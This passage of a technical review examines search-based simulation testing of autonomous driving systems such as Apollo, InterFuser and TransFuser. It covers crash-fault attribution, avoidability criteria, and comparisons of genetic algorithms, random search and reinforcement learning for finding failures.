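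Zheng and colleagues avoid the reruns. Their tool, HINT, uses language models to identify the faulty module from a recording of the failed run. It then compares what the code does at each step with the behaviour described in the design documents. On nine historical bugs, tested in Apollo 9.0, HINT found the right module eight times and listed the faulty code class among its top five candidates seven times. Claude Code, a general coding agent, listed the right class in its top five for five of the bugs. A difference of two bugs is weak evidence, but HINT also did better on 63 bugs that the researchers had planted. All 72 were known bugs that led to a failure within five seconds, so the test doesn't show how well HINT would handle new crashes found by evolutionary search.

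### End-to-end and vision-language models

Yan and colleagues tested modular and end-to-end systems with the same search method, *particle swarm optimisation*, in which candidates move through the search space towards the best scenarios found so far. Their version divides the candidates into separate groups to keep them varied. A setting controls how much the search favours danger over similarity to recorded traffic.

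The percentages below are the share of scenarios that ended in an accident at the most dangerous setting. InterFuser and TF++ are end-to-end systems, while CARLA's Behavior Agent follows simple rules.

| Situation | Apollo 9.0 | InterFuser | TF++ | Behavior Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 50% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| Cut-in | 15% | 67% | 47% | 48% |
| Cut-in with another car behind on the left | 15% | 54% | 49% | 39% |
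| Crossing traffic at a junction | 45% | 58% | 50% | 20% |
| Left turn | 46% | 41% | 49% | 24% |
| Right turn | 56% | 62% | 58% | 27% |

The end-to-end systems did much worse than Apollo in cut-ins, but the differences elsewhere were smaller, and InterFuser did slightly better than Apollo in left turns. Apollo received true positions, while InterFuser and TF++ relied on simulated sensors. That advantage can't fully explain the cut-in results, because the Behavior Agent also received true positions and still crashed about three times as often as Apollo. The search also adapted its scenarios to each system, so the four did not face identical tests.

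Even at the setting closest to recorded driving, InterFuser crashed in 40% of the scenarios where the car ahead braked, compared with 11% for Apollo. InterFuser's crash rate in the other five situations was between 3% and 12%. A search for only extreme scenarios could easily miss how unusual this weakness is.

One of InterFuser's crashes resembles Apollo's trouble with slow cars drifting into its lane. An NPC vehicle moves slightly over the lane marking and almost stops, and InterFuser drives into it. Li and colleagues could point to a wrong speed in Apollo 3.5's prediction module, but Yan and colleagues could only suggest that InterFuser's sensing or planning might be imprecise.

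Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can also misinterpret a scene. In a demonstration of Drivora, the platform for search-based testing, Cheng and colleagues found that one such system stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. This run would count as safe if it were scored only on collisions. They also found three automated cars blocking one another, a problem that would not arise with a single ego vehicle.

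Other generated traffic has produced more familiar failures. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the vision-language system LMDrive had a driving score of 87.7 on routes without other traffic and 80.4 in adversarial scenarios. Its route completion fell only from 92.2% to 89.9%, so most of the drop in score probably came from collisions and other infractions. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD drove well until adversarial vehicles appeared. In one junction scenario, VAD took no evasive action and crashed.

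Most of these failures involve the same situations that trouble modular stacks, such as cut-ins, junctions and slow cars in the way. The misread sign is the clearest example of a different kind of mistake, but one demonstration can't show how common such mistakes are.

### Repairs, and whether they last

Finding a flaw has rarely led to a documented repair. Li and colleagues report no response from Apollo's developers. Huai and colleagues submitted a fix for one of the eight types of bug they found, and the developers accepted it into the next version. The team does not say in the paper which type it was, and did not repeat the search on the repaired software.

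Yan and colleagues came closest to such a test when they compared three versions of Apollo by running their search on each. Their safety score has a maximum of 100 and weights medium-risk scenarios most heavily.

| Apollo version | Cut-in | Left turn | Right turn | Average of all six situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 50.3 | 74.6 |
| 8.0 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 61.8 | 83.9 |
| 9.0 | 90.4 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 85.1 |

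Apollo 8.0 fixed 52 planning issues and eight control issues, which is consistent with the large improvement. Version 9.0 mainly reorganised the code, and the average hardly changed, so the improvement in cut-ins lasted for one more release. But the comparison doesn't track individual bugs, and Apollo 9.0 still crashed in 15% of the most dangerous cut-ins.

Given these results, the age of the tested software matters. EVITA's 2026 experiments used the version of Apollo from the DoppelTest study, which was at least three years old by then. Some of the flaws EVITA found may not exist in version 8.0. The InterFuser and TF++ code that Yan and colleagues tested was about a year and a half old when their paper appeared in July 2025.

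Repairing a learned driving model usually means retraining it, as in the AutoFuzz experiment, and this can make the original problem worse. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) retrained AutoVLA, a model that turns images and text into driving actions, on a type of scenario where it often failed. Before retraining, AutoVLA completed 59.5% of the tests safely. This share was 22.7% after open-loop training, in which the model's actions do not affect what happens next, and 78.5% after two rounds of closed-loop training, in which they do. In a matching set of normal scenarios, the share of runs without a collision or other incident fell from 98.2% before any retraining to 96.3% after the closed-loop training, so the repair may have made ordinary driving slightly less safe.

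## Deciding whether a crash was the driving system's fault

A search that rewards collisions can succeed by making NPC vehicles ram the ego vehicle, which reveals no flaw in the driving system. Even without a search, every collision in the DoppelTest team's random tests was the other vehicle's fault. Some researchers filter out such crashes afterwards, while others change the search or the traffic so that fewer occur.

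### Traffic law and formal rules

The simplest filter comes from traffic law. Lu and colleagues note that the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law for American states, generally holds the rear vehicle responsible for a rear-end collision. A test program can therefore discard every run in which an NPC vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind. This would remove nearly all the collisions in the random tests, but only about a third of those in the AV-Fuzzer run that Huai and colleagues examined. Reckless lane changes caused the other collisions in that run.

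The filter can also discard real faults. In one type of crash that Lu and colleagues attribute to Apollo, the ego vehicle changes lane without leaving enough room for a car approaching from behind. If that car hits the ego vehicle's rear bumper, the filter discards the crash. Conversely, under the rear-end rule, the ego vehicle would be at fault for hitting a car that had just pulled in a few metres ahead and braked.

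*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal rules that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, calculates how much room each car owes the others. A car following another must keep a distance of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time. *b* is the braking it guarantees afterwards, and *B* is the hardest braking expected of the front car. A similar rule covers sideways distance. A car that cuts in too close breaks the sideways rule, so the ego vehicle is not to blame if it then responds as the rules require.

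The verdict depends on the constants. For two cars travelling at 41 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car must leave 17 m if b is 4 m/s², but only 9.6 m if b is 6.5 m/s². A gap of 12 m therefore breaks the rule with the first value of b and satisfies it with the second. The formula also assumes that the front car needs some distance to stop, which isn't true if it hits something.

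### Would another configuration have avoided it?

*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if the same driving system, configured differently, avoids it in the same scenario. This definition needs no traffic rules.

Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested an industrial partner's path planner in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*. The planner lists possible paths, scores each with a weighted cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. The search can change the weights. Suppose that staying in lane has a discomfort of 1 and a danger of 4, while swerving has a discomfort of 6 and a danger of 1. If both weights are 1, staying scores 5 and swerving scores 7, so the car stays in its lane and crashes. If the weight on danger is 2, staying scores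 9 and swerving scores 8, so the car swerves and the crash counts as avoidable.

Calò and colleagues tried two ways of finding avoidable collisions. The two-step procedure searches for a collision and then for planner weights that avoid it, but the first search may find only collisions so severe that no weights would help. They therefore also tried a combined search, in which each candidate consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights. This search looks for a large difference in danger between the original and the reconfigured planner, with the smallest possible change in the weights. It found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the two-step procedure found none.

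Weights that prevent one collision may not prevent others, so showing that a crash was avoidable doesn't necessarily provide a usable repair. Calò and colleagues later searched for weights that prevent several collisions at once.

The definition can also miss real faults. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that it treats every failure as a bad configuration of a sound system. If perception misses a car, no planner weights will make the ego vehicle avoid it, and the crash counts as unavoidable. The method also requires a planner with adjustable weights. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) likewise focus on the planner in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, separating avoidable from unavoidable accidents at junctions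 to find planner-specific defects.

### Aiming for the boundary

Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, look for crashes that a small change would have prevented, and for near misses that a small change would have turned into crashes. Their search minimises the cost

R = (1 + s)(v² + t²)

where *s* is the share of the car's side involved in the impact, *v* is the relative speed at impact and *t* is the lowest time to collision. In a crash, *t* is zero. For a near miss, the program works out *s* and *v* as if both vehicles had kept their speed and direction from the moment of lowest time to collision. Here are four invented runs.

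| Run | s | v | t | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | 0.1 | 2 m/s | 0 s | 4.4 |
| Slow near miss | 0.1 | 2 m/s | 1 s | 5.5 |
| Hard crash | 0.5 | 10 m/s | 0 s | 150 |
| Fast near miss | 0.5 | 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 150.4 |

The light touch ranks above the hard crash because a smaller change in speed or steering would have prevented the touch. The fast near miss ranks last, even though the ego vehicle was half a second from a serious crash.

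A crash near the boundary can still be the other driver's fault. In one experiment, Tuncali and Fainekos placed three cars between the ego vehicle and the NPC vehicle that the search controlled. Their new method, which grows a tree of partial simulations, found 11 collisions in 100 runs. An older optimisation method found two. One of those two happened at low speed and had a much lower cost than any of the 11, which supposedly made it ideal. In that crash, the NPC vehicle moved into the ego vehicle's lane, accelerated and hit it from behind while the ego vehicle was trying to get away. The cost function rewards crashes that either car could easily have prevented, so it can't determine which car should have prevented them.

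### DynNPC: traffic that plans around the ego vehicle

DynNPC, the tool by Lu and colleagues, tries to prevent unreasonable crashes during the simulation. Its genetic algorithm evolves the weather, the ego vehicle's route, the traffic lights, and each NPC vehicle's starting position, speed and driving strategy. A planner then drives the NPC vehicle. Whenever the vehicle has finished a manoeuvre, the planner chooses the next one in four steps:

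1. It predicts the ego vehicle's path, assuming constant speed.
2. It lists the manoeuvres that the rules allow. To brake or change lane in front of the ego vehicle, the NPC vehicle must be at least 30 m ahead. It may not cross solid lines, run red lights, or brake or accelerate harder than 8 m/s², Apollo's own limit.
3. It picks a manoeuvre whose path overlaps the ego vehicle's predicted path, or a random one if none does.
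4. It sets the speed according to the vehicle's strategy.

Suppose the ego vehicle will occupy the shared stretch of road between seconds 4 and 5, and this stretch runs from 40 to 45 m along the NPC vehicle's path. A yielding vehicle must not reach 40 m before second 5, so it averages less than 8 m/s. An overtaking vehicle must be past 45 m by second 4, so it averages more than 11.25 m/s. An adversarial vehicle drives at about 9 m/s and reaches the stretch while the ego vehicle is in it.

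Lu and colleagues compared DynNPC on Apollo 8.0 with four earlier tools, including CRISCO, which builds its traffic from patterns in recorded driving. The table shows averages over five 12-hour searches.

| Tool | Straight road: violations | Caused by the ego vehicle | Junction: violations | Caused by the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 246 | 37 (15%) | not tested | not tested |
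| AutoFuzz | 161 | 28 (17%) | 112 | 15 (14%) |
| CRISCO | 138 | 67 (49%) | 104 | 33 (32%) |
| BehAVExplor | 102 | 76 (74%) | 85 | 47 (56%) |
| DynNPC | 190 | 153 (81%) | 85 | 70 (82%) |

The paper's headline figure, a 125% increase in the share caused by the ego vehicle, compares DynNPC with the average of the other tools. DynNPC's lead over BehAVExplor alone is much smaller, especially on the straight road. In a later test at a roundabout in CARLA, the share was again 82%.

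Most of this improvement comes from the planner. When Lu and colleagues kept the planner but drew the starting conditions at random, the shares were still 79% and 80%. The genetic algorithm mainly increased the number of violations caused by the ego vehicle, from 89 to 153 on the straight road and from 54 to 70 at the junction.

These percentages cover crashes as well as illegal line crossings, red-light violations and runs in which the ego vehicle got stuck, for example because Apollo stayed behind a slow car it had room to overtake. Such runs help explain why a version with only yielding traffic also reached 81% on the straight road.

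Assigning blame is partly a matter of judgement. The study first used DIAVIO, a diagnosis tool that some of the same researchers had built using a language model, to determine whether the ego vehicle had caused a violation. Two people then independently classified each violation attributed to the ego vehicle, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). This figure measures only how consistently they classified those violations, and the paper describes no similar check of the violations that DIAVIO attributed to other vehicles.

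A search with a lower share can be more useful. With only adversarial traffic, the share on the straight road fell to 69%, but the search found 291 violations caused by the ego vehicle, nearly twice as many as the full tool. The full tool found slightly more distinct patterns, 11.8 compared with 10.0. An engineer with a good automatic filter might prefer the adversarial version.

### Room to stop or swerve

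Ghazal and colleagues measured how many of the crashes found by Teach-to-Crash, their search with language models, were avoidable. A crash counts as avoidable if at least one of these conditions holds at any sampled instant in the last two seconds before impact:

- The ego vehicle has at least 5 m of space to the side.
- The clear distance ahead is greater than v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m.

Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed in m/s, 6.5 m/s² is its assumed maximum braking and 1.5 m is a safety margin. Ghazal and colleagues chose these values themselves. They regard an avoidable crash as only weak evidence of a correctable flaw.

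In the chain collision that AV-Fuzzer found, Apollo began to brake at 41 km/h, or 11.4 m/s, with 7.3 m left. The distance it needed was

11.4² / 13 + 1.5 ≈ 11.5 m

so braking at that instant fails the test by 4.2 m. But a single earlier instant can change the verdict. At 41 km/h, the ego vehicle covers 4.2 m in 0.37 seconds. If the car ahead had already been stationary for 0.4 seconds when Apollo began to brake, the clear distance had been long enough, and the crash was avoidable. That instant would fall within the two-second window, because the impact came about 0.9 seconds after braking began.

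A swerve would have had to start before Apollo began to brake. Moving 2 m sideways at an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 41 km/h travels 10 m. It is therefore too generous to say that five metres of free space to the side would also make the crash avoidable at the moment braking began.

The distance test also handles rear collisions poorly. If an NPC vehicle rams the ego vehicle from behind on an open road, the crash counts as avoidable because the clear distance ahead is ample, even though braking would have made it worse. The program can exclude rear collisions, but Ghazal and colleagues do not say whether they did so for their results. One of their three example crashes is a collision at the right rear.

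The table shows the share of crashes that met the criterion when CARLA's traffic manager drove the ego vehicle at two different speeds.

| Method | 60 mph | 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 40% | 80% |
| PAFOT | 31% | 31% |
| ChatScene | 24% | 79% |

At 60 mph, Teach-to-Crash's share varied so much between its ten runs (a standard deviation of 18 percentage points) that its lead over PAFOT could be due to chance. Speed mattered more than the choice between Teach-to-Crash and ChatScene. Slowing the ego vehicle by 20% reduces the clear distance it needs from 57 to 37 m, which may be one reason both methods' shares rose so sharply. Ghazal and colleagues do not explain why PAFOT's share did not change.

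### Crashes that a careful driver would have foreseen

A strict filter can cause the opposite error by discarding crashes that a good driver would have prevented. To judge whether a crash was avoidable, Tran and colleagues simulate a good driver with a model from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. After noticing the danger, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess it and 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes, which reach their full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the driving system should have avoided it too.

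At 41 km/h, this driver needs about 25 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. The criterion used for Teach-to-Crash includes no reaction time, so its stopping distance is only 11.5 m. If an obstacle appears 15 m ahead, this driver could not avoid the crash, but the Teach-to-Crash criterion would count it as avoidable. The human standard may be too lenient for a computer that can react faster.

Tran and colleagues applied their model to oncoming cars that make a U-turn or swerve around an obstacle. They chose scenarios in which the careful driver could only just avoid a crash, and ran them with Autoware, with and without an added emergency brake, and with six end-to-end systems. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision, but every scenario had at least one run without a collision, which supports the conclusion that these crashes were avoidable. The emergency brake, which triggers when the time to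 collision falls below two seconds, prevented all of Autoware's U-turn crashes.

The careful-driver model only brakes, and it starts to react late. In a U-turn, its reaction time starts when the oncoming car enters the ego vehicle's side of the road. In a cut-in, it starts once the other car has moved 0.375 m sideways. A real driver might already have slowed down on seeing a car hesitate beside a gap, or might steer around it. The model therefore classes as unavoidable some crashes that an attentive person would have foreseen.

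DynNPC's experiments show that stricter rules for the traffic can have drawbacks. Lu and colleagues varied the minimum distance from the ego vehicle at which an NPC vehicle may start a manoeuvre. The table shows averages over the straight road and the junction.

| Minimum distance | Violations | Caused by the ego vehicle | Share | Distinct patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 405 | 142 | 35% | 7.0 |
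| 30 m | 138 | 112 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 40 m | 83 | 79 | 95% | 5.5 |

(For 30 m, the paper prints 117 violations caused by the ego vehicle, but its separate results for the two roads average 112.)

At 40 m, nearly every violation was Apollo's fault, but the search found 45% fewer such violations than at 20 m, and the fewest patterns of all. DynNPC also can't test how Apollo responds to a driver who runs a red light, because its traffic always obeys them.

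Zhang and colleagues argue in their review that a driving system should tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users, and that it is flawed if it doesn't. They know of no method for fully defining the conditions the system must handle, so the limit remains vague. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe how Waymo deliberately tests its system in situations where another road user starts a conflict and the ego vehicle must take urgent evasive action. A filter based only on who started the conflict would discard any crash in those tests.

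## Comparing evolutionary search with random search and other methods

Even after discarding crashes that another driver caused, it is still unclear whether a genetic algorithm finds more real failures than the same number of random tests. Published answers conflict, partly because studies measure different things. Most count failures, some measure how much the failures differ from each other, and a few measure their coverage of the *failure region*, which is the set of all test inputs on which the driving system fails.

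A hypothetical driving system crashes whenever a car cuts in 10 to 20 m ahead of it, and three searches look for these crashes.

| Search | Cut-ins that caused a crash | Failures | Average difference between two failures | Average distance from a failing cut-in to the nearest one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, evenly spaced from 10 to 11 m | 20 | 0.4 m | 4.1 m |
| B | two at 10 m and two at 20 m | 4 | 6.7 m | 2.5 m |
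| C | 10, 13.3, 16.7 and 20 m | 4 | 5.6 m | 0.8 m |

A finds the most failures, B finds the most varied ones, and C covers the failure region best. A would be enough for an engineer who needs one crash to debug. Only C's results suggest that the fault extends over the whole range from 10 to 20 m.

### Where genetic algorithms beat random testing

*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake. Each scenario had one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, with values based on the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. The genetic algorithm ran for five generations with a population of 40, and six runs made up one set of about 1,000 tests. The random method drew 978 tests per set from the same parameter values. Each method produced ten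 sets for each prototype.

| Average per set | Brake 1, genetic | Brake 1, random | Brake 2, genetic | Brake 2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 198 | 39 | 397 | 34 |
| Lowest and highest number of failures | 104–267 | 29–52 | 109–661 | 18–49 |
| Crash types found, out of five | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Pairs of parameter values covered | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The genetic algorithm found 5 times as many failures as random testing on the first brake and 12 times as many on the second, but its lead in crash types was much smaller. On the first brake, three of its ten sets included a head-on crash with the pedestrian coming from the left, compared with five for random testing. Klück and colleagues explain that crashes with the pedestrian from the right were easier to trigger, so the search concentrated on those. Combining six short runs probably made its results more varied, because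 each run started from new scenarios and had less time to converge than one long run would have.

The random baseline may also have been weak. On the second brake, none of its 9,780 tests produced a head-on crash with the pedestrian from the left. The study also included *combinatorial testing*, which chooses tests so that every combination of two or three parameter values occurs at least once. Covering every combination of three values took 21,418 tests, and 1.3% of them ended in this type of head-on crash. At that rate, the random tests should have produced about 130 such crashes, so they probably sampled some kinds of scenario far less often than others. Covering only pairs took 978 tests, which found all five crash types on the second brake but just 77 failures.

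*Performance Comparison of Two Search-Based Testing Strategies for ADAS System Validation*, an earlier paper by Klück and other colleagues, compared testing methods by how many simulations they needed to reach a critical time to collision. The genetic algorithm needed fewer than random testing or simulated annealing, which alters one candidate at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one.

*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (Ebadi, Helali Moghadam and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar advantage for a complete driving stack, Apollo 6.0. The tests used one scene, in which a pedestrian crosses from the right. The genetic algorithm found twice as many collisions as random testing in 200 simulations of about ten seconds each. It used no crossover and mutated candidates with probability 0.95. Its score added 1,000 for each crash, so a scenario that had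 already caused a crash was very likely to become a parent.

Ebadi and colleagues also found more variety among the genetic algorithm's failures. The average distance from one failing test to the others was 4.1 to 4.7 for the genetic algorithm and 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing. But this distance includes the colours of the pedestrian and vehicles, the weather and the time of day. Apollo received the true positions of all road users in these tests, so a different coat colour could hardly have changed its behaviour. A high average distance can also come from failures that cluster at the ends of the range, as in search B. The paper reports averages without the number of repeats or a statistical test, and many of the failures did not recur when the team ran the same scenario again.

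### Why a Pareto front leaves most failures out

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that even a search that finds the whole Pareto front may cover the failure region poorly. With two objectives, the front is at most a curve, while the failures usually fill an area.

Take an automated parking function that meets a pedestrian. The search has two objectives: a small gap between car and pedestrian, and a high car speed at the moment the gap is smallest. A run fails if the gap is below 1 m and the car is moving faster than 1 m/s. Suppose that the car brakes harder in the closest encounters, so its highest possible speed at a gap of *d* metres is

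v = 2 + d

At a gap of 0.5 m, a failing run can have any speed between 1 and 2.5 m/s. The run at 2.5 m/s dominates the others because it has the same gap and a higher speed. The front therefore contains only one speed for each gap and runs along the upper edge of the failure region. The table counts the failing combinations of gap and speed when both are measured in equal steps.

| Step | Failing combinations | On the front | Share |
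|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 145 | 10 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 14,950 | 100 | 0.7% |

Making the steps ten times finer cuts the front's share to about a tenth, because the front is a line within an area. A run with a gap of 0.5 m and a speed of 1.2 m/s is still a failure and may have a different cause, but Pareto selection does not favour keeping it.

With *m* objectives, the Pareto front has at most *m* − 1 dimensions. Sorokin and colleagues argue that the set of inputs that produces this front also has at least one dimension fewer than the set of failing inputs, provided that no input or objective is redundant. Adding objectives or using a better algorithm would not remove this difference.

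The argument assumes that failures fill a region with as many dimensions as there are objectives, and whether they do depends on how the test defines a failure. The assumption doesn't hold if only collisions count and one objective is the smallest distance, because every failure then has a distance of zero. Many of the searches on Apollo define failures this way. The argument also describes only where a search ends up, but a tester can keep every failure found along the way. Experiments are needed to measure how well those failures cover the region.

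### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues first need to know where the failures are. They run the system on an evenly spaced grid of inputs and keep the failing ones as a reference set *Z*. For a search that found the set of failures *A*, the measure is

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) × Σ over z in Z of (distance from z to the nearest member of A)

CID stands for Coverage Inverted Distance, and lower values are better. The last column of the first table in this section shows the same measure for a continuous range. In an example from the paper with two separate failure regions, CID is 0.163 when a search finds a handful of failures in each region, 0.237 when it finds failures spread well over one region but none in the other, and 0.084 when it finds failures spread well over both.

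Finding an extra failure can never make the value worse, so the measure, if anything, favours a search that finds many. It also requires many simulations. The parking test has three inputs, and trying 25 values for each takes 25³ = 15,625 runs. (The paper gives the time as 43 hours in one place and 87 in another.) At the 3.6 minutes per run that AV-Fuzzer needed with Apollo, the same grid would take 39 days, and each further input would multiply that by 25. Sorokin and colleagues propose the measure for comparing algorithms on small problems, not for everyday testing.

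### The parking and digit experiments

The parking system came from an industrial partner and ran in the PreScan simulator. The search varied the car's speed (up to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed, and when the pedestrian started walking. Each method ran ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run. NSGA-II used a population of 40 for 50 generations, and the failures it found in any generation counted.

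The experiment also included a diversified NSGA-II and OMOPSO, a Pareto version of particle swarm optimisation. The diversified NSGA-II adds an objective that rewards distance from earlier tests, and it replaces the most dominated candidates with random ones in every generation. Sorokin and colleagues chose the settings of all three algorithms after preliminary experiments, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

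They used three definitions of failure, from lenient to strict, to see whether the size of the failure region matters. The table shows the average CID for each.

| Share of grid points that fail | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 | 0.171 |
| 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 | 0.272 |

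Random search had the best average every time. For the largest failure region, all ten of its runs beat every NSGA-II run. In the runs that the paper plots for this region, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were packed close together, so its coverage was much worse, like that of search A in the first example.

The second experiment tested a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The search bent the strokes of a correctly recognised 5 until the network classified it as another digit. The experiment used 1,000 tests per run, ten repeats and 20 images. Random search again covered the failures better than the other three methods under all three definitions of failure.

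Adding diversity to NSGA-II narrowed its gap with random search by 52.1% on average (about 61% in the parking test and 44% in the digit test), but did not change which method ranked higher in any of the six comparisons. For the two smaller parking regions, the difference between the diversified version and random search was not statistically significant.

In the parking test, NSGA-II took an average of 1.5 to 4.5 iterations to find its first failure, depending on the definition of failure, compared with 5 to 10 for random search. Random search's average of 5, for the largest failure region, looks too high. If an iteration is 40 tests and 3.6% of random tests fail, the first iteration contains a failure 77% of the time, and the average should be about 1.3. NSGA-II's speed advantage is more believable for the smaller regions.

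### How far the result carries

Two thousand random tests cover a three-input space quite densely, about as well as a grid with 12 or 13 values per input. With ten inputs, the same number of tests is equivalent to a grid with only about two values per input. The digit test also seems to have had three inputs, since a grid with ten values per input gave 1,000 points.

More inputs can also make failures rarer. Suppose a system fails only if each input lies within a particular third of its range. With three inputs, the failure region is 1/27 of the space, or 3.7%, and 2,000 random tests find about 74 failures. With ten inputs, it is 1/59,049 of the space, and 2,000 random tests have only a 3% chance of finding any failures. A genetic algorithm with a useful score could still reach the failure region, and even if the failures it found were tightly clustered, they would cover more of the region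 than finding none. But if the failure depends on only three of the ten inputs, random search still finds about 74 failures.

The parking results hint at this limit. For the smallest failure region, NSGA-II no longer differed significantly from random search (p = 0.08). Sorokin and colleagues write that the difference between the two shrinks as failures become rarer, but the gap between the methods' averages stays nearly constant at 0.16 to 0.17, while the results vary more from run to run. With only ten repeats, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally.

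Apollo scenarios have many more inputs, and the evidence for them concerns variety instead of coverage. In the BehAVExplor experiments, where failures were not rare, the search without its behaviour reward found more violations than random testing but not more kinds of violation, which fits the same pattern. Sorokin and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier results. In a study of lane keeping, Humeniuk and two colleagues found that random search generated more varied tests than NSGA-II, contrary to the result of Ebadi and colleagues.

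A September 2026 test outside driving suggests that a search can find more failures without losing coverage. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, a search that rewards diversity found substantially more failures than random sampling and matched its average coverage of 78%. Coverage there means the share of failure clusters a method reached, a coarser measure than CID. Random sampling had the best coverage on one of the five applications, with 65% against 50%.

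### Reinforcement learning and a broken baseline

A genetic algorithm usually fixes the traffic's manoeuvres before a run starts, whereas a reinforcement learning agent chooses its next action at every step and can respond to the ego vehicle. Reinforcement learning should therefore suit traffic that has to react, but the evidence that it beats random testing proved fragile.

In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022), Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser in CARLA and reported that their tool, MORLOT, made it violate more safety requirements than random testing or evolutionary search did. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues reran the comparison between MORLOT and random testing with the same three routes and four-hour budget, but with 20 repeats instead of ten.

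They found a setting in the published code that changed how the program detected collisions. By default, the random baseline ignored the simulator's collision sensors and counted a crash only if the calculated distance between objects reached zero. In most actual collisions, this distance stopped just short of zero. MORLOT's collisions counted whenever a sensor reported them. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

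| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, MORLOT and random testing were statistically indistinguishable. The results for MORLOT and for random testing without sensors match the original study, so the sensor setting seems to explain MORLOT's reported lead over random testing. The replication did not rerun the evolutionary methods, and their place in the ranking is uncertain.

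MORLOT had learned almost nothing. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates an entry when the situation recurs. But MORLOT describes a situation with 19 values, most of them continuous, and treats even a tiny difference as a new situation. Nearly every step therefore added a row to the table, and the agent rarely revisited one. Li and colleagues suspected a similar problem when adaptive stress testing did worse than AV-Fuzzer. MORLOT also spent much of its time trying to make the ego vehicle hit fixed objects such as road signs. Its reward made these collisions look promising, but neither method caused one.

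Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and gave the agent the single aim of causing a collision between the ego vehicle and the car in front. The new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer than random testing on the left turn.

Random testing did better than the trained agent on the left turn, partly because of how the reward was designed. The agent received a reward at every step for a small distance between the two cars, and collisions were too rare to outweigh this, so it learned to bring its car closer without causing a crash. The random agent's steering commands mostly cancelled out, so its car drove straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped with its rear in the ego vehicle's lane, where TransFuser hit it. This result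 depended on where the obstacle stood, and the order might be different on another bend.

The failures were also similar. On all three routes, TransFuser hit a car that had stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, usually after that car had run into an obstacle, so twice as many collisions didn't provide twice as much information about TransFuser.

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can also be combined. In Dynasto, Humeniuk and colleagues first use reinforcement learning to find adversarial behaviour. They then replay the recorded behaviour while a genetic algorithm varies the starting positions, lanes and speeds, which the learning agent cannot control.

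### What a fair comparison needs

The MORLOT case shows why every method in a comparison needs the same test oracle, including the same collision sensor settings. Reading the code for such differences takes little time compared with the 720 hours of computation the replication took. A simple check is to replay one method's failures through the other's detector and see whether they still count as failures.

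The methods should also draw from the same scenarios under the same constraints. Klück and colleagues deliberately used the same input model for the methods they compared, but their random tests seem to have missed a type of crash that combinatorial testing found easily. Before comparing failures, a researcher can check the random sample, for example by counting how many scenarios contain two pedestrians.

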